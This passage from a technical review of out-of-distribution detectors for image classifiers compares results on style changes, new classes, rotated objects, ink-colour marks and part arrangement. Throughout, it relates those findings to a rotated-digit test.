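| Detector | Ordinary photographs against OpenImage-O | Ordinary photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
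| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

In the last column, sketches count as ID. All the values there are below 0.5, so the detectors usually gave a sketch of a known object a higher score than a photograph of a new one. Softmax made this mistake least often. The newer detectors' advantage over softmax also largely disappeared when the new classes were shown in a familiar style. ASH-B beat softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors beat softmax by less than 1 point.

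Yang and colleagues also tried to match the sizes of the changes. They used a separate network's features to measure how far each ImageNet-OOD image was from the nearest ImageNet photograph, then divided the images into 100 groups by distance. They did the same with ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in other styles. At similar distances, the energy score and two feature-based detectors, ViM and ReAct, still detected the new styles more easily than the new classes. This answers part of the objection to the DomainNet experiment, though a network's measure of distance may differ from a person's.

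Another check used five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any distribution, so detectors built on them should score about 0.5 on every test. They did on ImageNet-OOD, but they rated blurred photographs as more out-of-distribution than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less so. The same check would be easy to run on digits. If a detector built on an untrained network separates tilted digits from upright ones, pixel statistics are enough to produce the result.

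The researchers also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, the detectors scored the picture as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterwards, the figure fell to 95% for softmax, 84% for energy and about 61% for ViM and ReAct. This is only one picture, and blur from resampling it during the zoom may account for some of the fall.

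The main objection to these results is that a sketch counts as ID even when the classifier misclassifies it. When the researchers instead counted every misclassified image as OOD, softmax had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors in all five comparisons, including 0.768 with sketches. Max-Logit, a detector that uses the largest logit, beat softmax by 0.7 points at finding new classes but lost by 2.8 points at finding errors. The two detectors ranked the new-class images almost identically. Max-Logit gained its 0.7 points by scoring misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, which makes errors harder to catch.

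### Changes of different sizes

Long and colleagues think it is pointless to argue about where OOD begins, and measure how far each picture has moved instead. Their benchmark starts from CLIP, the model trained on images with accompanying text. They learn a matrix $W$ that rotates CLIP's feature vector $f$ and splits it into two halves:

$$(f_{\text{meaning}},\, f_{\text{style}}) = fW$$

They train the matrix on text alone. Given captions such as "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a car", the meaning half should change little when only the style changes, and more when the object changes. The style half should do the reverse. CLIP places a picture near its caption, so the same matrix can also split the features of pictures.

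The researchers then took about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures and measured how far each was from nearby ImageNet pictures, separately for meaning and style. They divided each distance into eight levels, giving 64 groups, and tested eight detectors on one network, using each group in turn as the OOD set. Ordinary photographs vary little in style, so the researchers also generated pictures in 51 styles, from pixel art to stained glass.

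The table shows how many points a detector's AUROC gained or lost per level, on average.

| Detector | Meaning, photographs | Style, photographs | Meaning, generated | Style, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

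Over the seven steps from the smallest to the largest change of meaning, softmax gained about 39 points on photographs. Long and colleagues report a gain of nearly 40% for most detectors, but GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about 9 and 6 points. They suspect that these two respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract. On the generated pictures, however, GradNorm responded to meaning as much as most other detectors did, so its small gain shows only how it behaves on one collection of photographs.

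The main weakness is the use of CLIP to judge the changes. The meaning half of its features classified 67.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, close to the 70.1% for the complete features. The style half classified 7.3% correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes, so it still contains some meaning. Changes of style and meaning also tend to occur together in real photographs. Of the 43,793 pictures with the largest change of style, 38,703 also had the largest change of meaning.

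These results and those of ImageNet-OOD can both be right, because the two studies compared different ranges of change. One found that detectors react more to style, and the other that meaning makes most of the difference. For example, an invented detector's score might rise by 1 for each level of meaning and by 2 for each level of style. In a collection of photographs with meaning levels from 1 to 8 and style levels of 1 or 2, meaning can move the score by 7 and style by only 2. But a sketch of a known object, at meaning level 0 and style level 6, scores 12, while a photograph of a new object, at meaning level 4 and style level 1, scores 6.

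Real detectors behave less regularly than this. Their AUROCs mostly fell slightly as the style of the photographs changed. Long and colleagues suggest that a mild change of style makes it harder for the network to extract the features that reveal a new object, while a drastic change is enough by itself to make a picture look foreign. Results on the generated pictures, which cover a wider range of styles, fit this explanation. Five of the eight detectors had higher AUROCs as the style changed more, and the Mahalanobis distance reacted slightly more to style than to meaning.

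The studies also differ in what they count as a mistake. Every group in the graded benchmark is OOD, so a high score for an unusual style always counts as a success. Yang and colleagues included known objects in unusual styles, which the detector was supposed to accept. A digit version of the graded benchmark would test letters at many angles but no tilted 4s.

The range of angles can similarly mislead someone who tests a detector on digits. If the test includes many letters and digits tilted by up to 10 degrees, the detector may seem to respond mainly to meaning. Adding digits turned on their sides may suggest the opposite.

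### Familiar objects turned on their sides

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closest to repeating the rotation test with photographs. In their framework, a detector is given one class, such as airplanes, and must flag all the others. Test pictures of that class still count as in-distribution after the researchers turn them by 90 degrees in either direction, flip them, crop them or change their colours. Copies with any of 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and blur, also count as in-distribution at each of five strengths.

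They tested four leading detectors on a small part of this, using CIFAR-10 airplanes and copies turned by 90 degrees. The last column below gives the AUROC for the upright and turned airplanes together, calculated by averaging their separate AUROCs. This assumes that the test contained equal numbers of each.

| Detector | Upright airplanes | Upright and turned together | Turned airplanes alone (calculated) |
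|---|---|---|---|
| FITYMI | 0.992 | 0.946 | 0.90 |
| PANDA | 0.875 | 0.760 | 0.65 |
| DN2 | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.50 |
| CSI | 0.898 | 0.521 | 0.14 |

If the assumption holds, CSI gave a rotated airplane a higher score than a picture of another class in about 86% of pairs. A quarter turn only moves pixels, so blur can't explain this result.

CSI's result is roughly what its training should produce, since it learns to treat transformed copies of the normal pictures as outliers. Rotating a photograph also rotates the sky and the horizon, so these detectors may have reacted to background features that a plain MNIST digit lacks.

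The drop is also smaller for some larger networks. Khazaie and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training picture in the features of four networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adding the rotated, flipped, cropped and recoloured copies lowered the average AUROC from 0.895 to 0.684 for ResNet-152, but only from 0.993 to 0.939 for a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16. On 30 ImageNet classes, the transformer's AUROC fell only from 0.9996 to 0.9988, but that test was easy because its pretraining had included all 30 classes.

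Much of ResNet-152's problem came from the lengths of its feature vectors. Scaling them all to length one raised its AUROC on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.684 to 0.909. The nearest-neighbour detector that Sun and colleagues proposed already includes this step.

The results differ by class, as they do for digits. With a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, the altered copies lowered the AUROC for frogs from 0.987 to 0.944 and for horses from 0.957 to 0.701. This may be because people photograph frogs from many angles, while horses nearly always stand upright. Only two of the five alterations were rotations, so these results suggest that class matters but don't measure its effect.

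The framework's summary number, the Generalizability Score, is the AUROC with the altered copies minus the AUROC without them. A value of zero is supposed to mean perfect generalisation, but a detector that gives every picture the same score also gets zero, because its AUROC is 0.5 on both tests. Whether every turned object should count as ID is also debatable, since a vehicle on its side may mean an accident.

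### Colour and the region that matters

The changes described so far affected the whole picture. Anthony and colleagues tested small marks, such as ink on skin, and found that detection depended on how closely a mark's colour matched the part of the picture the classifier uses. They tested 40 detectors, mostly on photographs of skin, and labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the mark. The classifiers learned to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using pictures without ink, rulers or colour charts.

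The lesions are reddish brown on average. Black ink is further from that colour than red ink is, but the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink. When a mark's colour was unlike that of the lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that use a network's hidden features, but by only 1.5 points for those that use its outputs or its last layer of features.

Red charts might come from different clinics than blue ones, so something other than colour could have caused the difference. The researchers therefore recoloured the charts, turning red, orange and yellow ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts. The researchers did not recolour the ink, however.

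In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares of different brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by about 6%. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, the distance detected dark squares better, by about 4%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because only the brightness of the hearts had changed.

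A possible explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in directions where the training images vary a lot. A step of 2 in a direction with a variance of 1 adds $2^2/1 = 4$ to the score, while a step of 4 in a direction with a variance of 16 adds only $4^2/16 = 1$. Anthony and colleagues found that similar and dissimilar colours differed mostly in high-variance directions. When they removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, the gap shrank for several detectors. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and the stronger version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

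The exact numbers are doubtful for several reasons. Only 22 pictures had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. The researchers trained each network 25 times, which averages out the randomness of training but doesn't make up for the small number of red-ink pictures. They also chose each detector's best settings separately for each type of mark, which nobody could do for marks they hadn't seen. With features from some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple. Some colours counted as similar were also almost as distant as others counted as dissimilar. On metal nuts, blue ink counted as similar at a distance of 40.9, and black ink counted as dissimilar at 45.1.

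The researchers call this the invisible gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many of them failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the game. The name is only an analogy, because the researchers didn't test whether doctors overlook black ink. Most people would probably notice the ink at once. If so, these detectors are weakest on some of the marks that people find most obvious.

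Across ink colours, the classifier's loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with the Mahalanobis AUROC, so a mark that is easy to detect does not necessarily harm the classifier much. TASTE aims to respond only to changes that affect the classifier's output, so it would be worth testing on these pictures.

The rotation test can't reveal this effect, because a rotated digit keeps the same white ink. A tester could look for it by adding small squares of different brightness to the margins of upright digits. If the detector finds white squares more easily than grey ones, the tester can retrain the classifier on black digits on a white background and see whether the pattern reverses.

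### Parts and their arrangement

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoOD, a detector meant to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. CoOD uses a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CLIP then locates each part in the picture, and the method blurs everything else. One half of the score measures how well each part matches its description, and the other measures whether the parts are arranged normally.

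For the arrangement, CoOD matches points on the object with points on similar training pictures. It then calculates

$$S_{\text{arrangement}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)} e^{-\lVert M(a_i) - b_j \rVert^2}\,\langle z_i, z_j \rangle$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the positions of two matched points, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their features, $n$ is the number of matches, and $M$ is the map that best aligns the two pictures. The result is high if the points line up and look alike, so a low value counts as evidence that the picture is OOD.

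The most relevant test resembles the sketch comparison with ImageNet-OOD. Liu and colleagues treated altered or difficult versions of 314 ImageNet classes, including sketches and other styles, as ID and clean photographs of the other 686 classes as OOD. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs from 0.498 to 0.690, and CoOD reached 0.796. A faster version that uses the same list of parts but doesn't locate them in the picture scored 0.683, so the list alone did not improve on the best existing detector.

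Even the full method has an FPR95 of 58%. If the office set a detector this good to accept 95% of tilted digits, the detector would miss more than half of the letters.

Another test used generated images of objects with one part in an impossible place, such as a cup with its handle inside. The image generator also made matched controls with the part in its normal place, using the same wording and the same random starting point. CoOD reached an AUROC of 0.942. Among the existing detectors, ViM reached 0.763 and most of the others were below 0.6. The equivalent for digits would be the invented characters made from familiar strokes.

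The researchers choose the weight that balances the two halves of CoOD's score on a validation set or on rotated and blurred pictures that they count as OOD. Using the altered pictures would tune the detector to flag the kind of change that the main test treats as harmless. This probably matters little, because in one test the AUROC stayed between 0.971 and 0.980 as the weight rose from 0.1 to 1.

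The arrangement score can also miss rotation, because the map $M$ can include a turn and so could align an upside-down 4 perfectly with an upright one. Unless the features themselves changed, this half of the score would not detect the difference. That is useful for someone who wants every 4 accepted, but it would not meet the office's specification, which requires a flag for upside-down 4s.

### Which digit findings recur

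The clearest similarity between digits and photographs is that a detector can do very well at flagging a foreign dataset and poorly at flagging new classes in a familiar style. This happens with generated digits, DomainNet and ImageNet-OOD, and it fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier needn't learn the features that would distinguish new classes. Detectors also respond to blur in photographs, even when the network has random weights, so tests on photographs need matched controls too. At least for CSI, rotating a familiar object by 90 degrees can raise its out-of-distribution score above that of a different object.

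Other digit findings may not carry over. Several networks misread most sideways digits with high confidence, but the AUROC of a large transformer fell only slightly when the test included turned photographs. The networks were trained only on upright digits and the transformer on a large, varied collection, so the contrast may reflect the training data more than the difference between digits and photographs. A test that only rotates digits also misses the effect of a mark's colour, which appears in photographs.

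Unlike the digit test, the photographic studies can't show whether a detector's response rises gradually with the angle or falls again for objects that look the same upside down, because they use quarter turns or complete changes of style. They also don't use people's ratings of how strange a picture looks. Instead, the researchers identify what changed using existing labels, CLIP or their own inspection.

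They also don't run the same detectors through both a rotated-digit test and a matching photographic one. Without that comparison, an engineer can't infer from a good result on digits how well a detector will work on photographs. A bad result is more informative, because if a detector responds to blur instead of orientation on plain digits, the engineer can look for that specific fault in photographs.
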